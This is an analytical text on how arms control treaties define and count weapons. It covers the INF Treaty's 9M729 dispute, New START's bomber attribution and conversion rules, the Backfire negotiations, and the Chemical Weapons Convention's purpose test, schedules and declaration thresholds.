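The INF Treaty measured the range of cruise missiles differently, as the distance a missile could fly in its standard design mode until it ran out of fuel. SALT II had defined cruise missile range the same way. A state therefore could not make a long-range cruise missile legal by testing it only over short distances, but other states had to establish how far it could fly.

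The United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a prohibited ground-launched cruise missile, and in 2017 publicly named it as the 9M729. American officials described two sets of tests. In one, Russia launched the missile from a fixed launcher and flew it well beyond 500 kilometres, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft. In the other, it launched the same missile from a mobile launcher and flew it less than 500 kilometres. The officials argued that the tests together had given Russia a mobile intermediate-range missile.

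Russia replied that the 9M729's maximum range was 480 kilometres, slightly less than the older 9M728's, because the new missile carried a heavier warhead. In January 2019 it displayed a launcher and a missile canister near Moscow. American officials stayed away, saying that a display could not show how far the missile flew. Russia also accused the United States in turn, chiefly of having missile defence launchers in Romania that could fire banned cruise missiles. Washington denied this.

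The Americans had a fair point about the display, since the outside of a canister shows little about the fuel inside. But they did not publish the flight data behind their own claim either, and the treaty's routine inspections had ended in 2001. When the United States left the treaty in August 2019, the two sides still disagreed about the missile's range. In October 2025 Ukrainian officials said that Russia had been firing 9M729s at Ukraine and that one had flown more than 1,200 kilometres. If they were right, the Russian figure was too low by far more than measurement error could explain.

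### Weapons outside every category

New START limited ICBMs, submarine-launched ballistic missiles and heavy bombers. In March 2018 President Putin announced several new strategic weapons, including two that can attack another continent but fit none of these three categories. Poseidon is a nuclear-powered torpedo, or underwater drone, that can carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean. Burevestnik is a ground-launched, nuclear-powered cruise missile with a claimed range far beyond that of ordinary cruise missiles.

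Avangard was easier to classify because Russia mounted it on the SS-19, which New START already listed as an existing type of ICBM, so the missile counted whatever it carried. Avangard is a glider that manoeuvres towards its target at hypersonic speed after the missile releases it. Russia might have argued that the whole weapon was not ballistic, since it glides for much of the way. Instead, Russia accepted that the missile counted and showed Avangard to American inspectors in November 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2019).

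New START distinguished "new types" of weapon from "new kinds". A new type was another ICBM, submarine-launched missile or heavy bomber, so it counted automatically. A new kind was an offensive weapon of strategic range that fitted none of those definitions. If either side believed that a new kind was emerging, it could raise the question in the treaty's Bilateral Consultative Commission.

Raising the question did not make the weapon count, and the commission had only two members, so neither could be outvoted. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* states that a government deploying a disputed non-nuclear weapon would have to try to resolve the matter but would not have to delay deployment. It adds that either side could have raised such a concern without the clause, which was included "only for emphasis".

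During the 2010 talks, the United States told Russia that it would not regard future non-nuclear systems as new kinds if they fell outside the treaty's definitions. It had in mind the long-range conventional systems, including gliders, that it was developing. Under this reading, the United States could still challenge Poseidon and Burevestnik as new kinds, since Russia describes both as able to carry nuclear warheads.

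By 2019 Russia was the one relying on the definitions. Its officials said some of its new weapons should not count under New START because they were neither deployed missile launchers nor heavy bombers. Anatoly Antonov, the ambassador in Washington, said Russia did not want to expand the treaty to include them. If a new treaty were to cover them, he said, Russia would insist on also discussing American missile defences and long-range conventional weapons. General John Hyten, who commanded American strategic forces, wanted to bring the new weapons under the existing limits.

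Russia was right that the treaty's definitions excluded the two weapons, and the United States was also right that it could ask for them to count. American and Russian experts had begun discussing the weapons by May 2019, but the two governments extended New START in 2021 without adding either one.

Putin announced successful tests of Burevestnik and Poseidon in October 2025. Russia's offer to keep to New START's limits for another year would not have covered either weapon. Since the treaty expired in February 2026, no agreement has limited the missiles that carry Avangard either. The treaty's clause on new kinds of weapons has also lapsed, along with the commission in which the two sides could have invoked it.

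## Which bombers and launchers counted, and how they were converted

The strategic arms treaties limited heavy bombers as well as missiles, but bombers are harder to classify by range. Unlike a missile, a bomber usually has to return, and it can fly further by refuelling in the air, flying economically or carrying fewer bombs. Negotiators also had to decide how many warheads to count for a bomber that normally flies without any, and what changes would remove it from the count.

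### Names, ranges and cruise missiles

SALT II avoided most of the range problem by naming aircraft. The *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979) listed the then-current heavy bombers as the American B-52 and B-1 and the Soviet Tupolev-95 and Myasishchev. A future type would count if it could do a heavy bomber's job in a "similar or superior" manner.

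Any other type of bomber also counted as a heavy bomber if its owner equipped it for cruise missiles with a range of more than 600 kilometres. Such missiles let an aircraft attack from well outside the enemy's air defences and add their range to the aircraft's, so a medium bomber could do a heavy bomber's work. SALT II applied this rule to conventional cruise missiles as well as nuclear ones. President Carter had at first wanted to exempt American conventional missiles, but his national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, pointed out that nobody could be sure a Soviet missile described as conventional really was.

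START I listed the existing heavy bombers and set two tests for new types. A type was heavy if any one aircraft had a range of more than 8,000 kilometres or was equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles. "Long-range" still meant more than 600 kilometres, but equipment for conventional missiles no longer made a type heavy. According to the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Terms and Their Definitions*, the treaty covered only types of air-launched missile tested from an aircraft or deployed on a bomber after 31 December 1986. The American side chose that date to exclude the Tomahawk, a naval missile that it had tested from an aircraft earlier.

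The treaty also specified how to calculate an aircraft's range. The calculation assumes that the aircraft takes off with full tanks and 7,500 kilograms of weapons, flies as economically as it can without refuelling, and lands with no more than 5 per cent of its fuel left. Without these conditions, each side could have chosen a load and a flight path that produced the range it wanted.

Because outsiders would still struggle to check the result, START I added a size test. A new bomber that covered more than 310 square metres when seen from above counted as heavy unless its owner satisfied the other side that it met neither of the other two tests. Satellite photographs could show the area, and the burden of proof fell on the owner, who had the flight data. Bombers built only for maritime work were exempt unless they carried long-range nuclear cruise missiles or were derived from a heavy bomber.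 The United States wanted this exemption so it could replace its P-3 Orion patrol aircraft.

The negotiators chose 310 square metres to cover new bombers about the size of the existing Soviet Tu-22M, which Americans called the Backfire, although the Backfire itself did not count.

### The Backfire

In 1970, American intelligence first saw the Backfire, a twin-engined bomber with wings that swept back for supersonic flight. Early estimates put its maximum range at 4,775 to 5,200 nautical miles, or about 8,800 to 9,600 kilometres, according to *The Backfire Bomber and the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks* (Croker, 1980), a US Air Force colonel's study for a State Department seminar. The first version fell short of that. Croker reprints published figures that give the improved version a combat radius of more than 4,600 kilometres. The radius is the distance an aircraft can fly out and still return,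 so doubling it gives a rough range of at least 9,200 kilometres.

The Soviet figure was about half as large. In January 1976 the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, told Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, that the official radius was 2,200 kilometres. When Kissinger asked about altitude and speed, a Soviet general answered that the figure assumed 10,000 metres and a maximum load, and that it might be 2,400 kilometres at 15,000 metres. Scowcroft's *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, which passed Kissinger's report on to President Ford, describes the exchange. Three weeks later a White House briefing paper, *NSC Meeting, 2/11/1976*, recorded the same claim as applying to a minimal load. Aircraft fly further when lightly loaded, so a radius of 2,200 kilometres with a minimal load would imply a much weaker aircraft than the same radius with a maximum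 load.

The Heritage Foundation's *The Soviet Backfire Bomber* summarises the American argument that the Backfire should count because it could take off from a forward base, fly high and below the speed of sound, bomb targets in the United States without refuelling and land in a third country instead of flying home. Senator Henry Jackson reportedly wanted about 50 Backfires counted because they could make such a one-way trip.

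The Soviet Union replied that the Backfire was for attacks on Europe, Asia and ships at sea. Soviet deployments supported this, with the aircraft divided about equally between the long-range air force and the navy. American agencies agreed that the Backfire was meant for those targets, and that it had at least a marginal ability to reach the United States. Croker reports that the Pentagon's arms control staff called it "the world's best medium bomber or the worst heavy bomber". The CIA's estimate of its range was well below that of the Pentagon's intelligence agency.

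Each government described a mission the Backfire could probably fly. But a rule that counted every bomber able to reach the other country one way would have been awkward for the United States, which had 75 uncounted FB-111 bombers and many more nuclear-capable aircraft based in Europe. American officials also left refuelling out of their estimates of the Backfire's range, because their own bombers depended heavily on tankers and they did not want to negotiate over tankers.

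In Moscow, Kissinger first proposed counting only future Backfires. His *Message From Secretary of State Kissinger to the President's Assistant* records that he then suggested a separate limit of 275 Backfires until the end of 1982, in return for a limit of 25 on American surface ships with long-range cruise missiles. Brezhnev rejected both compromises. Counting the Backfire would have forced the Soviet Union to give up other weapons, and Brezhnev had personally assured two American administrations that it was not a heavy bomber.

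SALT II therefore left the Backfire out, and the Soviet Union gave written assurances that it would not give the aircraft intercontinental range or increase its production rate. At the Vienna summit in June 1979, Carter asked for confirmation that the current rate was 30 a year. Andrei Gromyko, the foreign minister, refused to answer, but Brezhnev confirmed the figure the next day after further argument. The Soviet government later declined to be bound by Carter's view that a significant increase in the aircraft's range or payload would break the promise.

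START I repeated the compromise with firmer numbers. In a declaration of 31 July 1991, printed with the treaty's *Joint Statements* (1991), the Soviet Union said that the Tu-22M "is a medium bomber and is not a strategic offensive arm". It nevertheless promised not to give the bomber intercontinental reach "in any manner, including by in-flight refueling", and to keep no more than 300 at any one time, plus up to 200 in the navy. The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of Declarations and Statements Associated with the Treaty* adds that the two limits were separate, so the Soviet air force could not use any spare naval allowance.

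Like the CFE declaration on naval aircraft, this one was only politically binding. If the Soviet Union had built a 301st Backfire for its air force, the United States could have protested or retaliated politically, but it would have had no legal claim. In return, the Soviet Union kept up to 500 bombers from counting toward the treaty's limit of 1,600 missiles and bombers for each side. They would have used up almost a third of that limit. The United States got a cap on Backfires, which it had failed to get in 1976, without having to win the argument about their range.

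### Telling two versions of one aircraft apart

Strategic arms treaties usually counted bombers by type. The SALT II agreed statements (reprinted by the National Academies) and the START I definitions (published by the State Department) both define bombers as airplanes of certain types. A single aircraft with cruise missiles could therefore change the status of every aircraft of its type. This rule was strict, because air forces also use bomber airframes for tankers and reconnaissance aircraft.

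SALT II let either side treat versions of an aircraft differently if they had "functionally related observable differences". These are features, visible from outside, that show whether an aircraft can do a heavy bomber's job or carry long-range cruise missiles. The differences had to be visible because each side checked the other's compliance by satellite, and they had to relate to function because a cosmetic change, such as repainting the tail, is quick to make and doesn't affect what the aircraft can do.

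The Tu-95RTs, a naval reconnaissance version of the Tu-95 bomber, had such differences. It lacked bomb bays, external beams for hanging bombs or missiles, and equipment for controlling them, and it had extra radar housings under the fuselage and on its sides. The Soviet Union had 37 of these aircraft when it signed START I, and the treaty let it leave them out of its bomber count.

START I allowed inspections, so its requirements could be slightly looser. Versions of an aircraft had to be "distinguishable", and at least some of the differences had to be functional. A functional difference could be inside the aircraft if the owner added another difference on the outside. The owner chose the distinguishing features and did not have to make them visible to satellites. If the other side found them unconvincing, it could complain in the treaty's consultative body, the Joint Compliance and Inspection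 Commission.

This worked less well for the joints that attach weapons to an aircraft. American bombers used the same joints for many nuclear and conventional weapons, so the United States argued that the joints could not show which aircraft carried nuclear cruise missiles. The Soviet Union agreed to treat them as an optional distinguishing feature. It was more worried about a planned American missile, the TSSAM, which would hang from these joints on the B-52 and the B-2. Soviet negotiators said that if the United States tested the TSSAM on a B-2, the bomber might be able to carry long-range nuclear missiles too.

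The United States answered that the TSSAM was conventional and short-range, so testing it would not change the B-2's status. This was correct under the definitions, but it did not resolve the Soviet concern about the joint, and the Soviet side reserved the right to raise it again.

### Charging a bomber with an agreed number

Attribution means counting a missile or bomber as carrying an agreed number of warheads, regardless of its actual load. START I usually counted a missile as carrying the most warheads its type had carried in tests, but it counted bombers as carrying far fewer than they could.

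According to the Congressional Research Service, an American bomber equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads, although it could carry up to 20 missiles. A Soviet one counted as eight, although it could carry up to 16. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that the count of eight applied only to the first 180 Soviet aircraft. A bomber with only bombs and short-range missiles counted as one warhead, even if it could carry 16 or more.

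The two sides set these numbers by bargaining rather than by measurement. In 1976 Brezhnev proposed that a B-52 with cruise missiles should count as one toward a ceiling and a B-1 as three. Gromyko argued that the B-1 was supersonic and would reach its target sooner. Kissinger refused, and the Soviet side did not press the point.

New START counted each deployed bomber as one warhead, which further increased the discount for bombers that carried cruise missiles. The table applies the rules of both treaties to American bombers. The B-2 counted as one warhead under both because it carried no long-range cruise missiles.

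| | Weapons it could carry | START I count | New START count |
|---|---|---|---|
| One B-52H with cruise missiles | 20 | 10 | 1 |
| One B-2A with bombs | 16 | 1 | 1 |
| 46 B-52Hs and 20 B-2As | 1,240 | 480 | 66 |

The last row shows the American nuclear bomber force of September 2017, as described in Kristensen (2018), *New Data Shows Detail About Final Phase of US New START Treaty*. It treats all 66 bombers as deployed. Only 49 were deployed on the day of the count, so bombers accounted for 49 of the 1,393 warheads the United States declared. Kristensen estimated that about 300 bombs and cruise missiles were at the bomber bases. Counting those 300 weapons instead of the 49 would raise the total to 1,644, above the treaty's ceiling of 1,550.

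The United States followed the agreed rule, which also benefited Russia. The Deep Cuts Commission's *The Uncertain Future of New START* (2023) estimates that each side probably had 1,600 to 1,750 warheads on its missiles and at its bomber bases. The rule also gave both countries a reason to keep bombers, because adding cruise missiles to a bomber did not increase the total counted under the ceiling.

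Attribution could also overstate the number of warheads. The United States converted four Trident submarines to carry conventional cruise missiles, but did not cut out their missile compartments as START I required. Each submarine therefore still counted as carrying 24 ballistic missiles with eight warheads apiece. Together, the four added 768 warheads to the American total, although they carried none of them.

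The Moscow Treaty of 2002 limited each side to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed strategic warheads but did not define them or set a rule for counting them. The United States included bomber weapons stored near the aircraft, while Russia left out all bomber weapons, so their totals were not comparable. Counting one warhead per bomber gave a poor estimate, but both countries used the same rule.

### Conversion under New START

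Under START I, the surest way to stop counting a launcher was to wreck it. New START offered cheaper methods. The Congressional Research Service describes the main changes:

| Item | What START I required | What New START allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Missile silo | Dig it out to 8 metres or blow it up to 6 | The same, or fill it with rubble and gravel, or use another method |
| Submarine launch tubes | Remove the whole missile section, or cut out the tubes and the hull around them | Remove the hatches, their fairings and any gas generators |
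| Mobile launcher | Cut off and cut up the launching frame, and shorten the vehicle by 0.78 metres | Cut off the frame, and repaint the vehicle if it will be used again |
| Heavy bomber | Cut off the tail and wings, and cut the fuselage in two | Cut off a wing or the tail, or cut the fuselage in two |

The cheaper methods suited both countries. The United States had 100 silos that had been empty for years but still counted as if they held missiles. Russia had reportedly complained about the cost of the old procedures.

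An owner could also keep a launcher or bomber and convert it. The conversion had to make a launcher "incapable" of using ballistic missiles, or a bomber incapable of using nuclear weapons, and the other side had to be able to confirm the result. For bombers, the owner could modify the weapons bays and external attachments, modify the launchers that hold the weapons, or devise another procedure.

If the result of a conversion was ambiguous, the owner had to demonstrate it to the other side, but the other side had no right to reject the method. Under the CFE Treaty, by contrast, a single state could delay a helicopter's conversion indefinitely.

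New START relied on later inspections instead. The United States had to show Russia within three years that the tubes on its four converted Trident submarines could not launch ballistic missiles. After that, Russian inspectors who found one of the four in port during a base inspection could examine it again. They could do this up to six times over the life of the treaty, and no more than twice for any one submarine.

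The B-1B went through a similar process. The US Air Force had stopped giving these bombers nuclear weapons but had never converted them under START I's procedures, so each still counted as one bomber and one warhead. Under New START, the United States agreed to hold an exhibition in the treaty's first year to show Russia that converted B-1Bs could no longer carry nuclear weapons. Each converted aircraft had a distinguishing feature, which the parties recorded in the treaty database. Once the Air Force had converted every B-1B, the type would no longer count toward the treaty's limits.

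Converting only part of a fleet was harder to police. If some bombers of a type kept their nuclear role, the owner had to make the nuclear and converted bombers distinguishable and keep them at separate bases, unless the other side agreed otherwise. This rule applied to the B-52H, one of the two main subjects of the treaty's longest argument about conversion.

### The Trident tubes and the B-52Hs

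By the time New START's limits took effect in February 2018, the United States had converted 56 submarine launch tubes, four on each of its 14 Trident submarines. The other 20 tubes on each submarine could still hold missiles. The United States had also converted 41 B-52H bombers to carry only conventional weapons, finishing in early 2017.

The Navy reportedly removed the gas generators, which push a missile out of its tube, and bolted the covers shut. Less is public about the work on the bombers. A bomber's nuclear role depends partly on a connection that lets equipment on the aircraft arm the weapon, and a part that small is much harder to monitor than a silo.

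Russia announced in February 2018 that it had met the limits, but said it could not confirm that the American tubes and bombers could no longer perform their nuclear roles. It also complained about four silos that the United States used for training. The United States had reported these under START I as training launchers, which counted under New START. It now left them out and called them "training silos", a category that does not exist in the treaty. The United States argued that the treaty covers "full-scale" training launchers and that these silos could not launch anything. This reading is reasonable, but it would have been more persuasive if the United States had not reported the same silos under START I.

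In September 2022, the United States declared 800 launchers and bombers, exactly the treaty's limit. If Russia was right that all 101 disputed items should have counted, the true total was 901.

Russia's main technical point was that the changes to the tubes were reversible, and it was very probably right. A shipyard could fit new gas generators and unbolt the covers, and the tube was still the right size for a Trident missile. New START's protocol offered a more lasting method, making the tube too short or too narrow for the owner's smallest submarine missile, but the United States did not use it. Bombers are harder to convert permanently, because an aircraft that can carry heavy conventional weapons can nearly always carry nuclear ones after some rewiring.

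The conversions did not necessarily break the treaty. New START required that the tubes be incapable of launching missiles, but did not say this had to be permanent. It let the owner choose among several methods, including removing parts. The United States answered that the converted tubes and bombers could not perform their nuclear roles as they stood, and that Russian inspectors could come back to check for as long as the treaty lasted.

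Russia's best legal argument was its right to confirm the result of a conversion. An inspector looking at a bolted cover can see that the tube cannot fire that day, but not whether it could fire after a few weeks in a shipyard. Russia could fairly say that it could not confirm a result that might not last. But the treaty provided for a demonstration and did not require it to convince the other side. The United States therefore had the stronger legal case, though Russia had good reason to dislike the treaty it had signed.

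The two governments took the dispute to the Bilateral Consultative Commission. In March 2019 the Russian ambassador in Washington said Russia would not discuss extending New START until the United States dealt with its complaints about conversion. Later that year President Putin offered an extension without conditions, and in 2021 the two sides extended the treaty without resolving the dispute.

The United States and Russia came closer to agreement on the submarines than on the bombers. In June 2023 the United States said the two sides had worked out additional procedures for the launch tubes, which Russia could use once it resumed full implementation of the treaty. According to the Deep Cuts Commission, the B-52H conversions were still a matter for discussion at that stage.

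By then Russia had suspended the treaty. It had postponed a meeting of the commission in November 2022, and it refused an emergency session the following March. The State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* records no commission sessions and no American inspections in Russia in 2024. The United States had barred Russian inspectors in return, so Russia could not re-examine the tubes either. New START expired in February 2026 with the B-52H question still open. Its expiry also ended the inspection regime that the United States had relied on when it defended reversible conversions.

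## How the Chemical Weapons Convention combines a purpose test with lists

The B-52Hs in the New START dispute were nuclear bombers before their conversion. Many of the substances covered by the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) have no military history, and those that do may now have much larger civilian uses. Armies used chlorine as a poison gas in the First World War, but the world now produces and uses more than 55 million tonnes of it a year, according to The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?*. No government would accept a ban on chlorine, and a limit high enough for industry would still leave any army with as much as it wanted.

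A list of banned chemicals would also fail, because chemists keep making new compounds and a state could look for a poison that the negotiators had left off or never heard of. The negotiators therefore based the ban on a chemical's intended use, so that it covers every toxic chemical, known or unknown, and used the three schedules to guide declarations and inspections.

### The purpose test, clause by clause

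Under the general purpose criterion in Article II of the convention, a toxic chemical is a weapon unless its owner intends it for permitted purposes and its type and quantity fit those purposes. The OPCW, which carries out the inspections, publishes the convention on its website.

Article II defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals "through its chemical action on life processes". The definition sets no minimum toxicity and covers chemicals from any source, including living organisms. It excludes ordinary explosives because they kill by blast. It also extends to precursors, meaning any reactant that takes part at any stage in making a toxic chemical. Without an exception, a ban this broad would outlaw much of the chemical industry.

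The exception covers four kinds of purpose:

- industrial, agricultural, research, medical, pharmaceutical or other peaceful purposes
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons
- military purposes that do not depend on a chemical's toxicity as a method of warfare
- law enforcement, including domestic riot control

An army may therefore own toxic chemicals. The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* gives fuels, lubricants and cleaners as examples.

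The exception for permitted purposes applies only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". The American analysis points out that police may use some toxic chemicals but could not use nerve gas to recapture escaped prisoners. A laboratory that needs a few grams for research cannot justify holding several tonnes, even if its research is genuine. Even a single gram is a chemical weapon if its owner intends to poison someone with it.

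This rule makes prohibition the default, much as Article III of the CFE Treaty counted every tank unless an exception applied. It is also open-ended, so a new poison is a chemical weapon under Article II without any amendment to the treaty. New START was not open-ended in this way, and it did not cover Poseidon or Burevestnik.

Article II applies a different test to hardware. Munitions and devices count as chemical weapons if they were "specifically designed" to do harm by releasing toxic chemicals, and so does equipment designed for use directly with them. The parts of the definition apply "together or separately", so an empty gas shell is a chemical weapon, but ordinary artillery and aircraft are not, even if they could deliver chemical weapons. Inspectors can therefore examine the design of shells and spray tanks, much as they did with battle tanks and helicopters.

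### Chlorine in a factory and in a depot

Suppose a plastics factory keeps 500 tonnes of chlorine and uses that amount every month. Chlorine is toxic, but the factory's stock is not a chemical weapon because its purpose is industrial, its type suits the process and its quantity matches consumption.

An army with the same 500 tonnes of chlorine in a depot could also pass the test. If it uses 500 tonnes a year to disinfect water at its bases, the purpose is permitted and the quantity fits. If it uses only five tonnes a year, it has a 100-year supply and would need to explain why it holds so much. Gas shells in the next building would be illegal in themselves and strong evidence that the chlorine is meant for weapons.

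A chemist could not tell which chlorine was legal by testing a sample from each storage tank. The factory's chlorine could become a weapon without leaving its storage tank if its owner agreed to supply it for an attack. The CFE settlement on naval tanks could ignore who commanded a battle tank because battle tanks are built to fight, but most of the evidence of chlorine's purpose comes from who owns it and what surrounds it.

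### The three schedules

The OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* contains the schedules and the criteria for putting a chemical on each of them.

| | Schedule 1 | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk to the convention | High | Significant | Some |
| Past production or use as a weapon | A reason to list it | Not among the criteria | A reason to list it |
| Role as a precursor | Final single step to a Schedule 1 chemical | Final stage or otherwise important | Important |
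| Legitimate use | Little or none | Not in large commercial quantities | Possibly in large commercial quantities |

The parties must consider these criteria, but the annex does not weight them or combine them into a score. A chemical can go on Schedule 1 without any history as a weapon, for instance because its structure and properties resemble those of a chemical already listed there. Commercial importance matters almost as much as danger, so two equally poisonous chemicals could end up on different schedules because industry needs thousands of tonnes of one and has no use for the other.

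Some entries in the schedules name a whole family of chemicals, so the drafters did not have to list every substance. This is similar to the CFE type rule. India's national authority for the convention (NACWC) reports on its *Handbook on Chemicals* page that the 2024 edition of the OPCW's handbook covers 2,236 scheduled chemicals. The parties first amended the schedules in 2019, according to the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022).

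The annex states that the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". A dye works can legally use a Schedule 3 chemical, and chlorine counts as a weapon when it is loaded into a gas shell, even though it is not on any schedule. The ban therefore extends well beyond the part of industry that inspectors visit.

This division makes such a broad ban easier to administer. If every toxic chemical required a declaration, governments would have to report bleach and pesticides, and the OPCW would receive more forms than it could process. The drawback is that a state can break the convention with a chemical it never had to declare.

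### Thresholds in grams, kilograms and tonnes

Only Schedule 1 has a real ceiling on quantity. *Regime for Schedule 1 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, reproduces part of the convention's Verification Annex. Under these rules, a state may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total at any time, and acquire no more than one tonne a year. It may use them only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, a shorter list than the one in Article II. A state must also be able to justify any amount below one tonne.

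Most production must take place at one small facility that the state has approved and that inspectors visit and monitor with instruments. Each of its reaction vessels can hold at most 100 litres, and their combined volume, not counting very small vessels, cannot exceed 500 litres. The state may also approve one other facility to make up to 10 kilograms a year for protective purposes, and others to make up to 10 kilograms a year each for research or medicine. Laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine do not have to declare anything, so nobody reports their holdings to the OPCW, although these still count toward the national one-tonne limit.

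The other schedules have no ceilings. A plant can make any amount for permitted purposes, but its government has to declare the plant above one threshold and accept routine inspections above another. In the table, "2A" covers the toxic chemicals in Schedule 2 and "2B" covers the precursors. An asterisk in the annex marks the 2A chemicals with the strictest thresholds.

| Chemicals | Activity that counts | Declaration above | Routine inspection above |
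|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2A with asterisk | Production, processing or consumption | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Other Schedule 2A | Production, processing or consumption | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2B | Production, processing or consumption | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | Production | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Unscheduled organic chemicals, added together | Production | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
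| One unscheduled organic chemical with phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | Production at one plant | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

Setting the declaration threshold below the inspection threshold is useful because plants just below the inspection threshold still appear in the records. For Schedule 2 chemicals, the declaration threshold is a tenth of the inspection threshold, according to the UK government's *Annual past electronic declaration for Schedule 2 chemicals* (2025). Both thresholds also apply to each of the previous three years and to the year ahead, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Regime for Schedule 2 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals*, so a plant that drops below a threshold for one year can still be covered.

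The last two rows cover plants that make no scheduled chemicals. The Australian Government's *Notification of a Facility Producing Unscheduled Discrete Organic Chemicals* defines an organic chemical as any compound of carbon except its oxides, sulphides and metal carbonates. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Regime for Other Chemical Production Facilities* excludes sites that make only explosives or hydrocarbons.

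States declare these plants because of the equipment in them. The UK government (2016) calls the plants' production capabilities "versatile", meaning a plant that makes a harmless product this year might make something else next year. CFE states had to report look-alike vehicles for a similar reason.

### Mixtures

Industry often handles scheduled chemicals in diluted form, so a plant could avoid every threshold in the table if the rules didn't cover diluted chemicals. The Verification Annex generally exempts weak mixtures, unless the total weight of the scheduled chemical and the ease of recovering it pose a risk. It left the parties to agree on the numbers later.

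The OPCW's *Guidelines regarding Low Concentration Limits for Declarations* (2000) exempt mixtures containing 30 per cent or less of a Schedule 2B or Schedule 3 chemical, whatever the total weight. A plant that produces 1,000 tonnes a year of a mixture containing 30 per cent of a Schedule 3 chemical therefore does not have to declare it, even though the plant makes 300 tonnes of the chemical, ten times the declaration threshold.

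The OPCW did not set low-concentration limits for Schedule 2A chemicals until December 2009, more than twelve years after the convention entered into force. Its *Guidelines regarding Low-Concentration Limits for Declarations of Schedule 2A and 2A\* Chemicals* (2009) exempt mixtures containing up to 1 per cent of such a chemical from declaration. Between 1 and 10 per cent, a mixture is exempt only if the yearly amount of the chemical is below the inspection threshold. This is a better rule than the flat 30 per cent limit because it does not exempt large volumes of a fairly weak mixture.

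Each country had to apply the decision made in The Hague through its own law, so identical plants in different countries can have different duties. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) issued its rule lowering the American threshold for Schedule 2A mixtures almost 14 years after the decision. In 2025, the OPCW was still asking governments whether they had applied it, in its *Fifteenth Survey on the Implementation of Decision C-14/DEC.4*. India's NACWC lists a flat threshold of 1 per cent, which is stricter than the decision requires.

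### One chemical site under all the rules

The table applies the international thresholds to an imaginary site with five activities.

| Activity | Amount a year | Declaration | Routine inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumes a Schedule 2B chemical | 4 tonnes | Yes | No |
| Processes a mixture with 8 per cent of an ordinary Schedule 2A chemical | 600 kg of the chemical | No | No |
| Makes a Schedule 3 chemical | 250 tonnes | Yes | Yes |
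| Makes one unscheduled organic chemical that contains phosphorus | 180 tonnes | Yes | No |
| Makes chlorine | 5,000 tonnes | No | No |

The rules for the 2A mixture depend on both its concentration and the weight of the chemical in it. At 8 per cent, with 600 kilograms of the chemical, the mixture is exempt. At 12 per cent, with the same 600 kilograms, the site would have to declare the activity but would stay under the inspection threshold. If the site processed twice as much of the 8 per cent mixture, the chemical would weigh 1.2 tonnes, and the site would have to declare the activity and be open to inspection.

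The site's output of the phosphorus chemical is 180 tonnes, which is 20 tonnes below the threshold for inspection. If the site also made 50 tonnes of any other unscheduled organic chemical, its combined output of 230 tonnes could make it subject to inspection.

Chlorine is by far the largest item on the site, but it does not appear in the declarations because it is neither a scheduled chemical nor, since it contains no carbon, an organic one. According to The Trench's article, it was left out because no negotiator of the late 1980s or early 1990s expected anyone to choose chlorine as a weapon again, and because the volumes are too large for inspections to be workable. The OPCW, in *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons*, acknowledges that attackers have since used it. States must take "necessary measures" to keep even unscheduled chemicals to permitted purposes,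 but this leaves chlorine to national police and licensing, with no routine international check.

### Converting weapons plants to civilian production

The convention required states to destroy the plants that had made their chemical weapons. Its definition of these plants goes back to 1 January 1946 and covers equipment and buildings for filling munitions or for the final stage of making Schedule 1 chemicals. It also covers the same stage for any other chemical that could serve as a weapon and has no permitted use above one tonne a year, so a state could not exempt a plant just because its product was unlisted.

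A state could ask to keep a plant for civilian work in "exceptional cases of compelling need". The Verification Annex, on the OPCW website, sets out the procedure:

1. The owner submits a justification, a conversion plan, and an explanation of how it will prevent the plant from remaining on standby for weapons production.
2. Inspectors visit within 90 days, and the OPCW's Director-General recommends conditions.
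3. The Conference of the States Parties, in which every party has a seat, decides. If a party objects, the governments concerned have up to 90 days to look for a solution before the Conference takes its decision.
4. The owner destroys all specialised equipment and removes the special features of the buildings while inspectors are present.

The converted plant cannot make, process or consume any Schedule 1 or Schedule 2 chemical. It cannot make other highly toxic chemicals either, unless the OPCW's Executive Council decides that this would pose no risk.

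For ten years after the conversion, inspectors have unimpeded access to the plant at any time. They may look at every area and piece of equipment and take samples anywhere. The owner reports on its activities each year. After that, the Executive Council decides what further checks are necessary.

If the owner and the Executive Council cannot agree on how to check a conversion, the rules default to continuous monitoring by inspectors, in person and with instruments.

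The original deadline for conversion was April 2003, six years after the convention entered into force. States that joined after that date could not have met it, so in 2005 the parties added a paragraph giving each of them up to six years from its own entry.

Under Article V, a converted plant must be no more capable of being turned back into a weapons plant than any other civilian facility that does not handle Schedule 1 chemicals. This is more realistic than New START's requirement that a launcher be "incapable" of firing missiles, because almost any chemical plant could contribute to a weapons programme with enough time and money. A bolted Trident tube would have failed this comparison, since it was closer to firing a missile than a tube never built for one.

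States declared 97 production facilities in 14 countries and, according to the United Nations, had destroyed or converted all of them by the end of 2018. They destroyed 74 and converted 23, and India's NACWC reports that seven of the converted plants remained under OPCW monitoring. Converting nearly a quarter of the plants is a lot for an exception meant for compelling need, but the Conference had to approve each conversion, and states then had to allow open access to the plant for a decade.

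### Proving a purpose

No instrument shows what an owner intends to do with a chemical, so the convention's inspectors have to work from quantities, records and surroundings.

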